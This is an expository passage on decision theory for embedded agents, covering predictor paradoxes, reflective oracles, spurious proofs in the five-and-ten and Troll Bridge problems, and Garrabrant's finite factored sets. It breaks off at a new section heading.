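Two FairBots can respond to each other because there is a pair of moves that satisfies both programs. Some loops have no consistent answer. Suppose an agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and a predictor tells her which one she will take. She has decided to take whichever note he doesn't name, so no announcement can be right. Logicians call this kind of argument diagonal. It takes whatever answer a method would give and constructs a case in which that answer is false.

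Scriven's chooser had to work out the prediction herself and could run out of time. This agent is told the prediction, so some other assumption must fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says the predictor may be inaccurate or may keep the prediction to himself. He can still be right if he seals the prediction in an envelope that she opens only after choosing. The prediction might also never arrive. If he predicts by simulating her, he has to simulate her hearing his announcement, but he doesn't know what he will announce until the simulation ends, so it never ends. Similarly, ContrarianBot finds no proof about its own copy.

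The predictor could also announce a probability. If she always takes the note announced as less likely, the only announcement that can be right is 50%, and it is right only if she breaks the tie by tossing a fair coin. A fixed rule for ties, such as taking the five, would make it wrong.

Her policy determines how many announcements can come true:

| Policy | On hearing "five" | On hearing "ten" | Announcements that come true |
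|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the five | five | five | "five" |
| Always take the ten | ten | ten | "ten" |
| Obey | five | ten | either |
| Do the opposite | ten | five | neither |

Only the contrary policy in the last row leads to a paradox. The obedient policy has two consistent answers, so the predictor can choose what the agent does by choosing what to tell her. If he wants to keep the ten, he announces "five" and is right. *Embedded Agency* points out that the agent chooses her policy, so she can choose one that benefits her. Here she should always take the ten, which leaves the predictor only one true announcement.

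### Matching pennies

Two players can create the same paradox even if neither is contrary for its own sake. In matching pennies, the first player wins a dollar if both show the same side of a coin, and the second wins it otherwise. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) supposes that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's code. If the first shows heads and the second can predict this, the second shows tails. But if the first can predict that, it shows tails too, and then the second switches to heads. Because the first player copies the other's move and the second reverses it, each trip round the loop reverses the move, and none of the four combinations of moves is stable.

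Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also playing the game. Making the machine more powerful doesn't remove this limit. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will finish, cannot in general predict a program that consults the oracle itself. A stronger oracle could, but it would fail on programs that consult it, and so on.

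Game theory avoids the paradox by letting players randomise. In the only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time. But this treats the players as special objects that must be listed in the game's description. A program that meets an opponent somewhere in its surroundings has no such list. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted programs that could reason about opponents the same way they reason about rocks or clouds.

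### How a reflective oracle answers

Their solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. The programs may also toss coins. A question consists of a program M and a number p, and asks roughly whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M has to finish with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. The oracle follows three rules:

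- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is always "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the answer is always "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, both answers are acceptable, and the oracle may pick one at random with any odds.

Each call gets a fresh random draw, even if the question is the same as before. A contrary program can now ask about itself:

```
Contrary():
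    ask whether Contrary() outputs 1 with probability above 1/2
    if the answer is "yes": return 0
    otherwise: return 1
```

Let x be the probability that this program outputs 1. If x were above ½, the oracle would always answer "yes", so the program would always return 0 and x would be 0. If x were below ½, the oracle would always answer "no", so the program would always return 1 and x would be 1. Both cases contradict the assumption, so x must be ½. When x is ½, the oracle may randomise, and it must answer "yes" half the time because any other odds would change x. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.8 instead, x would be 0.8 by the same reasoning, and the oracle would answer "yes" 20% of the time.

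The oracle still gives useful information about this program. Asked whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above 0.4, it always answers "yes", and for 0.6 it always answers "no". By asking about closer and closer thresholds, a program can estimate its own probabilities to any precision. But it can never confirm that a probability is exactly ½. If it could, it could return 1 for certain in that case, which would recreate the paradox.

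A graph with the forecast of x on the horizontal axis and the resulting value of x on the vertical axis shows why randomising works. The contrary program's graph is at height 1 for forecasts below ½ and at height 0 for forecasts above it. A consistent forecast lies on the diagonal, where forecast and result are equal, but the graph jumps across the diagonal at ½. Random answers when the forecast is exactly ½ fill the gap with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal halfway up. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy the rules for all such programs at once, using a general form of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers graphs of this kind.

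The rules also cover programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer "yes" for thresholds below 0.3 and "no" for thresholds above 0.5, and can give either answer in between. Two copies of Mirror never return anything, so the oracle could treat them as cooperating with any probability.

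### From oracle answers to equilibria

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1. The payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and u₁ and u₀ are the expected payoffs of acts 1 and 0. The agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above ½ exactly when act 1 has the higher expected payoff. The agent takes the act given by the oracle's answer, so it needs only one question and never runs its opponent.

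In matching pennies, let act 1 be showing heads, and let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. The first player wins with probability b by showing heads and 1 − b by showing tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability b. The second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were above ½, the first player would always show heads, so the second would always show tails and b would be 0. If b were below ½, the first would always show tails, so the second would always show heads and b would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so b is ½, and by similar reasoning so is a. The players' random behaviour comes entirely from the oracle.

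Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that such agents play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules on their questions. Conversely, for suitable finite sets of questions, one can build a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers. The agents follow causal decision theory, since each compares its own acts while holding the others' behaviour fixed. Two of them therefore defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they have identical code. The oracle lets them predict each other, but they don't cooperate as two FairBots do.

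The drawback is that many oracles satisfy the rules. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputs 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". It can always output 1, always output 0, or output each half the time, and all three are consistent. Similarly, suppose two drivers have to pick the same side of the road. They both keep right under one oracle and both keep left under another. Under a third, each tosses a coin, so they crash half the time. Every Nash equilibrium of a game has an oracle that produces it, and the definition doesn't favour one oracle over another.

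*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* describes a later variant that drops the requirement that answers be independent. Each answer only has to be correct given that the oracle gave it. This could let two drivers in a game of chicken share a random draw instead of tossing separate coins, but it allows more consistent answers and doesn't choose among them.

### Opponents who learn about each other

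In these examples, the agents know the game and each other's code. Players who have to learn what their opponents do face another loop, which Kalai and Lehrer described in 1993 as the grain of truth problem. A player who starts with a list of strategies her opponent might use, each with some probability, can learn to predict him if his actual strategy is on the list. But if he chooses his best reply to a similar list of her strategies, that reply may be missing from her list. The Future of Humanity Institute explains that adding it creates a new best reply that is also missing, and so on.

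In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) solve this by listing every strategy that a program with access to one shared reflective oracle can follow. A best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also on the list, because a program can find it by asking the oracle which action gives more reward. They prove that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game, but not each other's strategies, eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up showing heads about half the time. If the players don't know the game either, the result needs Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts on it for a while, and then picks again.

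Earlier theorems had suggested that no such list could exist. One of them, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every randomised strategy on the list, there is also a deterministic one that always picks an act the randomised strategy would choose with reasonable probability. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this theorem with another contrary agent. They number all the programs, and in round t the agent does the opposite of what the oracle answers about program t. Every deterministic program disagrees with the agent in the round matching its own number, so Nachbar's assumption fails.

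Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both acts have exactly the same expected payoff, and a tiny random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that such arbitrary changes fall outside their setting, and that the oracle can make the payoffs exactly equal because it determines how programs that never finish are counted. This answers the objection but shows how much the result depends on the oracle.

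No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable: a program can get as close to them as one likes by revising its answers, though it never knows how close it is. A more serious difficulty is that all the players need the same oracle. Two drivers will crash if one's oracle has everyone keep right and the other's has everyone keep left. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. *Embedded Agency* adds that such agents need unlimited computing power, so they have no doubts about mathematics.

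The oracle gives a consistent answer but does not give the computations an order in logical time. Its answer about the contrary program depends on what the program does, which depends on the oracle's answer, and neither comes first. By contrast, GroundedFairBot's calls form a sequence that ends at a random stop, and the levels in the FairBot argument have a lowest level.

### Sentences about one's own belief

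A single agent can form a loop with no consistent answer just by having beliefs, as with Garrabrant's sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." Suppose the agent's penalty is the square of the difference between her probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. If she assigns 0.3, the sentence is true and her penalty is 0.49. If she assigns 0.8, it is false and her penalty is 0.64. Her lowest possible penalty is 0.25, which she gets by assigning exactly 1/2 and so making the sentence false.

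A critic in the comments disputed Garrabrant's view that the usual arguments for Bayesian probability fail here, saying that those arguments don't involve time. He cited Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability as the only acceptable extension of ordinary logic to uncertain statements. He also thought a Bayesian can handle such cases by including the agent in the model. Besides, most of the future, such as the date when the Sun will engulf the Earth, doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

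The point about the Sun rests on a misreading of Garrabrant. He places a fact in the agent's future only if she influences it, so that date isn't in her future. The point about modelling is right for an onlooker, who can be certain that the sentence is true if he knows that the agent assigns it 0.3. But the agent can't use knowledge of her own probability in this way. If she knows that she assigns the sentence less than ½, she should assign it 1, because it is true. If she knows that she assigns it ½ or more, she should assign it 0, because it is false. So she can obey the laws of probability only if she is unsure what probability she assigns, much as a program with a reflective oracle can estimate its probability but never confirm the exact value.

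Garrabrant and colleagues show how a logical inductor, the market in mathematical statements, handles such sentences. For each day n, they construct a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p, and they prove that these prices converge to p. Suppose p is 80 cents. If the price kept falling clearly below 80 cents, a trader could buy each time and collect $1 on a true sentence. If it kept rising clearly above 80 cents, a trader could sell shares in a false sentence each time. Neither can go on forever, so the price has to settle near 80 cents.

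*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares these sentences to the unexpected hanging, a puzzle about a prisoner whose execution has to come as a surprise. Its example is the claim that you will assign a probability below 80% to this very claim at precisely 10am tomorrow. Expecting the claim to be true raises your confidence and makes it false, while expecting it to be false lowers your confidence and makes it true. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side you will be on.

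The market and the oracle both remove the paradox by smoothing out a jump, but their numbers mean different things. The oracle's ½ is the real chance of a random event, while the market's 80 cents is the price of a sentence that is definitely true or false each day. Whether the sentence is true depends on a price difference too small for traders to exploit.

### Proving that the smaller note is better

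The existence of a consistent answer doesn't make the answer a good one. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent again chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, but there is no predictor. She wants only the money and knows her own code. The following version simplifies the one in *Embedded Agency*:

```
Universe():
    return Agent()

Agent():
    if PA proves "if Agent() = 5, then Universe() = 5,
                  and if Agent() = 10, then Universe() = 0":
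        return 5
    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent takes the five only if it finds a proof that the ten would bring less, which seems a sensible precaution. One would expect it to find no such proof and take the ten. Call the sentence in quotation marks S. PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves S. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the five.
2. The universe returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
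3. The agent does not take the ten, so "if Agent() = 10, then Universe() = 0" is also true, because a false statement implies anything.
4. So if PA proves S, then S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent therefore takes the five. Its reason for rejecting the ten is true only because it rejects the ten. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof and reports that an agent with a limited search makes the same mistake if it searches long enough, so thinking for longer makes its choice worse.

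The argument has the same form as the one showing that FairBot cooperates with its own copy. S is true exactly when the agent takes the five, and the agent takes the five exactly when PA proves S. Likewise, FairBot cooperates with its copy exactly when PA proves that it does. Such a definition has only one solution, so taking the five is the only answer the agent's code allows, rather than the worse of two consistent answers.

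In another version of the problem, taking the five and taking the ten are both consistent answers. Evidential decision theory values an act by the payoff the agent expects given that she performs it. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* considers an agent who is certain that she will take the five. Calculating her expected payoff given that she takes the ten requires dividing by the probability that she takes it, which is zero, so the result could be anything. If it is $0, she takes the five, and her certainty was correct. She could equally have been certain of taking the ten. The bad answer is also unstable, because if she gives the ten a probability of even one in a million, her expected payoff given the ten is exactly $10, and she takes it. The post uses this instability to design an agent that always takes the ten.

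### Ways to avoid spurious proofs

The agent in the code looks only for a proof that favours taking the five. It could instead search for any proofs about what its actions would lead to, shortest first, and act on those. It would quickly prove that taking the five yields $5 and taking the ten yields $10, and so take the ten. But *Embedded Agency* notes that spurious proofs can be short too. If the universe does the same thing in a more complicated way, the intended proof gets longer, while the spurious one barely gets longer.

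Adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent who is 95% sure that she faces this problem can still make the same mistake when she reasons about the case where she does face it. Uncertainty about her own hardware may even give her a bad reason for her choice. Suppose she almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. Going right would then be a sign that she was malfunctioning, which would have many other bad consequences. So she goes left, even if the right path is better for an agent that works properly.

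She could also explore by occasionally taking each act at random, which would give her real experience of both notes. She must not be able to predict when she will explore, or she could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about her ordinary choices. But an act may have different consequences when it is a rare experiment. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her code. If she steals only in rare random experiments, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think it worth punishing, so her experiments would teach her that stealing benefits her. But if she steals as a matter of policy, she doesn't get the job.

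Under the chicken rule, an agent that proves it will not perform some act performs that act at once. This makes the agent contrary, but only toward its own proofs. If PA is consistent, it can never prove that the agent rejects the ten, because the agent would then take it. The agent can therefore no longer infer "taking the ten brings $0" from a proof that it does not take the ten.

### Troll Bridge

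Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that defeats the chicken rule. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the simplest version, crossing has utility 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, and not crossing has utility 0. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest utility, and it doesn't cross if there is a tie.

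Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves a better payoff for crossing, such as 10.
3. PA can also check that the agent crosses, so it proves that the payoff is both −10 and 10.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
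5. So if PA proves X, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent can also prove that staying off yields 0, so it never crosses. As in the five-and-ten problem, the agent rejects an act because of a proof about that act, so it never tests the proof. Unlike the agent in that problem, this one has an excuse for its choice, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent. But it is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, when it ought to be unsure.

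The ladder of levels used for FairBot explains this certainty. At level 0, PA proves a contradiction, so the agent finds a proof that crossing pays 10. It crosses, and the bridge blows up. At every higher level, the agent stays off the bridge. "If the agent crosses, it gets −10" is therefore true at every level, but the agent crosses only at level 0, so its only example of what crossing would bring comes from a case where PA proves a contradiction.

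A commenter thought the reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but he compared the agent's decision to judging a chess move. A player has to work out what a move leads to without first assuming that she would be mad to make it. Otherwise she may avoid a move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it.

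A second version supports Demski. The agent uses probabilities and follows the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise, it picks the act with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent thought crossing had a 1% chance of causing the explosion, its expected payoff from crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. But a similar proof makes the agent certain that the payoff would be −10. It would stay off even if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001, so it isn't weighing the risk.

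Demski likens this to the smoking lesion. A hidden fault makes the agent more likely to cross and also makes crossing dangerous, so the agent avoids crossing because crossing would be a sign of the fault. According to Demski, a logical inductor that explores can still make this mistake. It may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. He leaves out the details, and an agent with limited time would need a bounded form of Löb's theorem, as Critch's limited FairBots did. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

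The loop already has exactly one consistent answer, so neither letting the agent randomise nor giving it a better rule for choosing among consistent answers would solve this problem. The agent lacks a sound way to suppose that it crosses. We can easily suppose this from outside, but the agent has only its own code to reason from.

Demski calls the result a catch-22. Agents need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but every version of Troll Bridge relies on some form of that rule or on random exploration, which is closely related. He thinks one could replace the rule with a full account of logical counterfactuals, which nobody has yet, or accept that some agents will fail at Troll Bridge. He doesn't claim that such cases are common. Accepting the failure seems better for now, since few outcomes depend on an agent's reasons for acting, whereas a spurious proof can lead an agent without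 the chicken rule to turn down an ordinary $10 note.

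## Can separate levels of description remove the loops?

The agent in the five-and-ten problem bases its choice on a proof about that same choice, so the proof and the choice each seem to come after the other. Garrabrant hopes to resolve such cases by separating rough descriptions from detailed ones. A rough version of an event could come before a decision, while the event in full detail comes after it. For this to work, he needs a definition of "before" that covers both versions.

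### A rough version that comes first

Garrabrant set out this idea in 2021, beginning with ordinary decisions. An agent works out what an act would lead to and then acts on the answer. In a sense the consequence causes the act, so he describes agency as time travel. Readers objected that agents act on a model of the future, not on the future itself, and that the model may be wrong, as stock market losses show. Garrabrant's solution uses the same distinction, placing the agent's model of the consequences before the act and the consequences themselves after it.

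He treats two harder cases the same way. In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the choice comes before the predictor fills the boxes, and the physical act of choosing comes afterwards. When two FairBots cooperate, an abstract proof of their cooperation comes before the full, step-by-step run of either program.

Garrabrant doesn't think giving each agent its own order is enough for two FairBots, although it would be simpler. He wants to say that each program's cooperation causes the other's, and he considers this loop an important part of the case. Separate orders would hide the loop, and he isn't sure which direction he would assign to which program. People also draw loops for ordinary feedback, such as a heater that responds to the temperature it changes. The looped drawing is useful even though one can unroll it by giving every moment its own node.

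### Why causal graphs resist the idea

A rough description is usually a function of a detailed one. For example, the energies of the particles in a gas determine its temperature. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that causal graphs cannot handle such variables properly. The proof uses the average of several numbers, but temperature works the same way.

Suppose a thermometer measures the temperature with some random error. Once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about the reading from the particles' energies. The temperature is also uninformative once we know all the energies, because we can calculate it from them. But the reading does depend on the two together. No causal graph can represent all three facts, because any graph that separates the reading from the energies given the temperature, and from the temperature given the energies, also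 separates the reading from both. The obvious graph, with arrows from the energies to the temperature and from the temperature to the reading, wrongly allows the temperature to be informative even when we know every energy.

The arrows also point the wrong way for Garrabrant's purpose, because the energies determine the temperature and he needs the rough version to come first. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan illustrates the problem with a game of Go. If a player's expectation is a rough version of what will happen, an arrow runs from what happens to her expectation. Arrows also run from her expectation to her move and from her move to what happens, completing a loop. Garrabrant replies that, if one draws arrows at all, the arrow between the rough and full versions should start at the rough one.

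Reversing that arrow, so that the rough node comes before the detailed one, creates another difficulty. We can add a second copy of the rough node after the detailed one and compute its value from the detailed node. The two copies always agree, so no observation distinguishes them, and we can swap them. We then have no reason, from the graph, to say that the rough version came first.

One reader replied that the two copies play different roles in the model, and that one could also add another logical node as their common cause. Yudkowsky's graph for the two calculators has such a node. Adding one works well when the person drawing the graph already knows which way the arrows go. But the new node has the same value as the two copies, so we still need a reason to put it first.

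Another reader mentioned a proposal by Roland Poellinger, who joins the choice and the forecast with an undirected edge. Intervening on the choice leaves this edge in place, so information can pass back to the forecast. Garrabrant told Filan that anyone who wanted to keep using graphs should at least draw such an edge, but he himself gave up graphs. He thinks a variable is just the information it carries, so two copies with the same information are a single variable, and it makes no sense to ask which copy another variable depends on.

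### Possibilities and factors

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) starts with a finite set of possibilities instead of variables joined by arrows. A variable is any question about which possibility is the actual one. Formally, it is a partition of the possibilities into groups, one for each answer. Two questions that produce the same groups are the same variable.

Drawing a card from a pack has 52 possible results. "What is the suit?" divides them into four groups of 13, and "What is the rank?" divides them into 13 groups of four. Any choice of a suit and a rank picks out exactly one card. A set of questions with this property is a factorization, and each question is a factor. A finite set together with one of its factorizations is a finite factored set. Garrabrant thinks of the factors as independent sources of randomness, or as primitive facts used to build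 all the others.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. "Is the card red?" has only the suit in its history, while "Is it the ace of spades?" has both the suit and the rank. A smallest set always exists, because if two sets of factors each determine a variable, the factors they share also determine it.

Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, as with "Is the card red?" and "Is it an ace?". Garrabrant's main theorem is that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every assignment of probabilities that makes the factors independent.

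The theorem also covers independence given a third fact, which needs a more careful definition of history. Two coins flipped separately are orthogonal. But if you learn that they landed the same way up, you can work out each result from the other, so the history of each coin given that fact contains both coins.

X is before Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history. X is strictly before Y if Y's history also contains at least one factor that X's does not. Equivalently, X is before Y if everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. Garrabrant considers this a natural meaning of time even outside his theory.

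### Finding an order in two bits

Let X and Y be two bits, and let V be whether they match. Suppose the factors are X and V. Then X's history contains only X. Y's history contains both X and V, because it takes both to determine Y. So X is strictly before Y.

We can sometimes infer from data which factors to use. Suppose X is 1 with a probability of 60%, Y matches X 90% of the time whatever X is, and V records whether they match. Then V is independent of X but not of Y, because the match rate is about 93% when Y is 1 and about 86% when Y is 0. Garrabrant proves that X comes strictly before Y in every factored set in which X is orthogonal to V and V can vary. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in X's history is in Y's history or V's. X and V are orthogonal, so their histories share no factors, and all of X's history is in Y's. By the same argument, all of V's history is in Y's.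 V can vary, so its history has at least one factor, which Y's history therefore contains and X's does not.

A causal graph with only X and Y as nodes could not have settled their order, because an arrow in either direction fits the probabilities. The new method finds the order by also considering V, a function of X and Y. It is unclear whether the method can always find an answer. Garrabrant didn't know whether any algorithm could always decide if a given order follows from a given set of facts about independence.

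The factors also help explain why some counterfactuals are clearer than others. Suppose both bits are 0, and we ask what would happen if X were 1. We change the factor X, keep the factor V at "match", and get 11. Asking what would happen if Y were 1 is too vague to have a single answer, because we could change X and get 11, or change V and get 01. Garrabrant calls a variable counterfactable if fixing its value also fixes every factor in its history, which is true of X in this example but not of Y.

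### An order that cannot loop

The definition gives Garrabrant two of the properties he wanted:

1. If X is a rough version of Y, any factors that determine Y also determine X. X's history therefore lies inside Y's, and X cannot come strictly after Y.
2. Each step to a strictly later variable adds a factor to the history and removes none, so no series of such steps can lead back to where it started.

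The first property is weaker than the claim that rough versions come first. A card's colour is a rough version of its suit, but both have the suit as their whole history, so neither comes strictly earlier. A rough version comes strictly earlier only if the detailed version depends on something the rough one doesn't. The first property also requires the rough version to be exact. Filan points out that a player's guess may be wrong, and then it isn't a function of what happens. Garrabrant grants this but thinks exact functions are still useful in simplified models, such as one that treats two calculators as always agreeing.

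The second property follows from the definition alone, just as dates based on proof length could not loop because they were numbers. It therefore doesn't show that Newcomb's problem or a pair of FairBots has no loop. To show that, someone would have to describe these cases as factored sets without leaving out what made them seem to loop.

The theory can handle some cases where each player responds to the other. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob moves first, and the second player sees the first one's move. Before the toss, each player's move may depend on the other's, and the two moves tie in the time order because they have the same history. Alice's move comes before Bob's given heads and after it given tails. Garrabrant defines time given a fact in this way and suggests that it might flatten some causal loops, but he isn't sure the definition has any deeper meaning.

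### Newcomb's problem as a factored set

A reader asked Garrabrant for worked examples such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. His 2021 paper mentions both only briefly, to illustrate a definition of observation. An agent observes a fact if she can safely assume it when deciding what to do. This requires that her choice is orthogonal to whether the fact holds, and that if the fact doesn't hold, her choice makes no difference to anything she cares about.

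In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent fails the first condition, because her choice affects whether the second box is full. In counterfactual mugging, she fails the second condition. Her choice on tails affects what Omega pays her on heads, so she cannot safely assume that the coin landed tails. These results agree with the usual updateless reasoning, but they don't explain where the factors come from.

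We can model the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem as a small factored set with two factors, the agent's choice and whether the predictor errs. The choice has one factor in its history and the forecast has both, so the choice comes before the forecast. But we could instead use the forecast and the error as the factors. The forecast would then have one factor in its history and the choice would have both, which reverses the order.

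Frequencies can sometimes decide between these two descriptions. Suppose 70% of agents take one box, and the predictor errs 1% of the time whichever choice they make. Her one-box forecasts are then wrong about 0.4% of the time, and her two-box forecasts about 2.3%. The error rate depends on the forecast but not on the choice, which favours putting the choice first. If half the agents took each option, the error rate would depend on neither, and the frequencies would favour neither order.

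A third description uses a fact about the agent's character as one factor and adds separate sources of error for the choice and the forecast. The choice and the forecast then share a factor, but neither comes before the other. Smoking and cancer are related this way in the lesion puzzle, and perhaps a hitchhiker's payment and a face-reader's verdict are too. The theory can express all three views of a predictor, but someone still has to find out which is right.

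If the predictor never errs, the choice and the forecast carry the same information and are a single variable. When Filan asks what detail a perfect forecast would leave out, Garrabrant gives a similar answer. What the agent does is one variable at one point in logical time, and it affects both how the boxes are filled and how her hand moves. On this view, ordinary Newcomb's problem has no loop and doesn't need separate levels of description. It seems to loop only because logical time and physical time run in different directions.

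Garrabrant thinks levels are needed when the agent can partly simulate the predictor and see a forecast of her own act. The forecast has to leave something out, because a full record of her computation cannot fit inside that computation. The forecast is a rough fact that she uses during the computation, and the full record is the detailed version of that fact.

This explains how a forecast of an act can be an input to the act, but it doesn't make every forecast possible. If the predictor's announcement were a rough version of the agent's choice, the two would have to match. They can't match if the agent always takes the note that the predictor doesn't name.

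### Two FairBots as a factored set

Neither the 2021 paper nor the 2024 one works out a factored set for two FairBots. We can try it with the version that searches for proofs of limited length. Suppose we don't know whether the limit is high enough for a proof of mutual cooperation to exist. We treat this as one factor and add another for each program's incidental details, such as the order in which it checks possible proofs.

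The full run of each program then has two factors in its history, which are whether the proof exists and that program's own details. As Garrabrant hoped, the existence of the proof comes before both runs, and neither run comes before the other.

But each program cooperates exactly when the proof exists. "The proof exists", "the first program cooperates" and "the second program cooperates" therefore divide the possibilities in the same way, so they are one variable. Whether the two programs form a loop depended on whether a program's move can influence a proof about that move. We can't ask that question in this factored set, because the move and the proof's existence are the same variable. This removes the loop, but it also removes the sense in which each program's cooperation causes the other's, which Garrabrant wanted to preserve.

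Someone who agrees with him that variables are only information may accept this, since on that view there was only one fact to explain, but anyone who thinks that influence can run between a program and a proof about it will say that the theory omits that influence.

### A report that comes before its source

One critic questioned whether Garrabrant's order should be called "time". Suppose Bob knows the contents of two envelopes and tells Alice only what is in the first. If the two contents are the factors, the history of Alice's knowledge contains one of them and the history of Bob's contains both. Alice's knowledge therefore comes before Bob's, although she got it from him. This conflicts with clock time, with ordinary causation, and with the order of computation, since one can work out what Alice knows from what Bob knows, but not the reverse. If Alice learned both contents and then forgot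 one, her later knowledge would come before her earlier knowledge in Garrabrant's order.

Garrabrant accepted that his order can disagree with physical time. He compares the information in Alice's knowledge with the information in Bob's, and he thinks there is in some sense nothing more to say about the physical knowledge. Since Bob knows everything Alice knows, "Alice is before Bob" means the same as "Alice is before Alice and Bob together". He speaks of time rather than causality partly because of such cases.

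The critic then asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that X is before Y. Garrabrant admitted that he had no great answer and that this was not a good sign, but he offered three partial answers. The first is that reasoners are more likely to know X without knowing Y than the reverse. The second is that anything useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. The third is that if a causal graph without functional relationships contains both variables and matches the probabilities without coincidences, it has a path from X to Y. He added that an agent gathers information as it learns, so it is natural for "later" to mean "more information".

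These answers show that the order is useful for reasoning about knowledge, but they don't fully answer the objection. The order was supposed to show an agent what her choice can affect. If Alice edits what Bob told her, Bob's knowledge doesn't change, even though her knowledge comes first in the order. The factors in a variable's history show what it depends on, but if one variable's history is included in another's, that doesn't show that the first variable acts on the second.

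The critic also worried about systems that evolve by fixed rules, since the state at any moment can be used to describe their possibilities. Garrabrant agreed that a large computation of this kind has an enormous number of factorizations, each with its own order, but he thinks probabilities can often single out the starting state. Suppose a system has two cells, and at each step the first stays the same while the second becomes 1 if the two cells differed and 0 if they matched. If the cells start out independent, with probabilities that are not exactly one half, they are no longer independent after one step, which distinguishes the starting state from the next one.

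After two steps, both cells return to their starting values. In the factored set, they are the same variables as at the start, because they carry the same information. The critic pointed out that a system with many parts may eventually become so mixed that almost nothing looks correlated. Its final state would seem to contain many orthogonal variables, which would prevent anyone from proving a reasonable order. Garrabrant replied that the parts would then be only approximately independent.

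### Where the possibilities come from

A computation has only one possible output, unlike a card draw or a coin flip. If we count only logically possible outcomes, every question about finished computations has a single answer, so every history is empty and all computations tie. To get an order, we have to include possibilities that somebody has not yet ruled out, as in the example with the FairBots' limit on proof length.

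The order then depends on what that person knows, so this approach doesn't give a single order that holds for everybody. Once she works out a computation's output, that output no longer varies for her. Its history becomes empty, and it moves to the beginning of her order, before everything that is still uncertain. This resembles Demski's view that an agent's logical future depends on how long the agent has been thinking.

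Garrabrant hoped to get the possibilities and their probabilities from a logical inductor. Soon after the discovery of logical induction, he and others considered using Pearl's methods to infer logical causality from an inductor's probabilities. He now thinks this approach could not have worked, because too many mathematical statements are functions of one another. He considers factored sets much closer to what is needed but "still far from ready".

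Probabilities of exactly one half are one major obstacle. Suppose an inductor gives a 50% probability to each of three statements: one distant digit of pi is even, another is even, and the two are either both even or both odd. Any two of these statements are independent, so any two could be the factors, and the third would then come later. This gives three different orders. No factored set can match all three independence relations, because a statement that shares no factor with either of the others shares none with the two taken together, yet those two determine it.

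Garrabrant told Filan that the theory, like Pearl's, treats such exact values as coincidences. But a reasoner who has no evidence about a digit will naturally assign it exactly one half. Filan added that a computer can output only computable numbers, which are a negligible share of the numbers between 0 and 1. A theory that sets aside special values may therefore set aside every probability a computer could assign. Garrabrant suggested adding rules about which factors or answers one may swap, so that two unknown digits could count as interchangeable. He had not worked out what one could then infer from the probabilities.

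### Later versions of the theory

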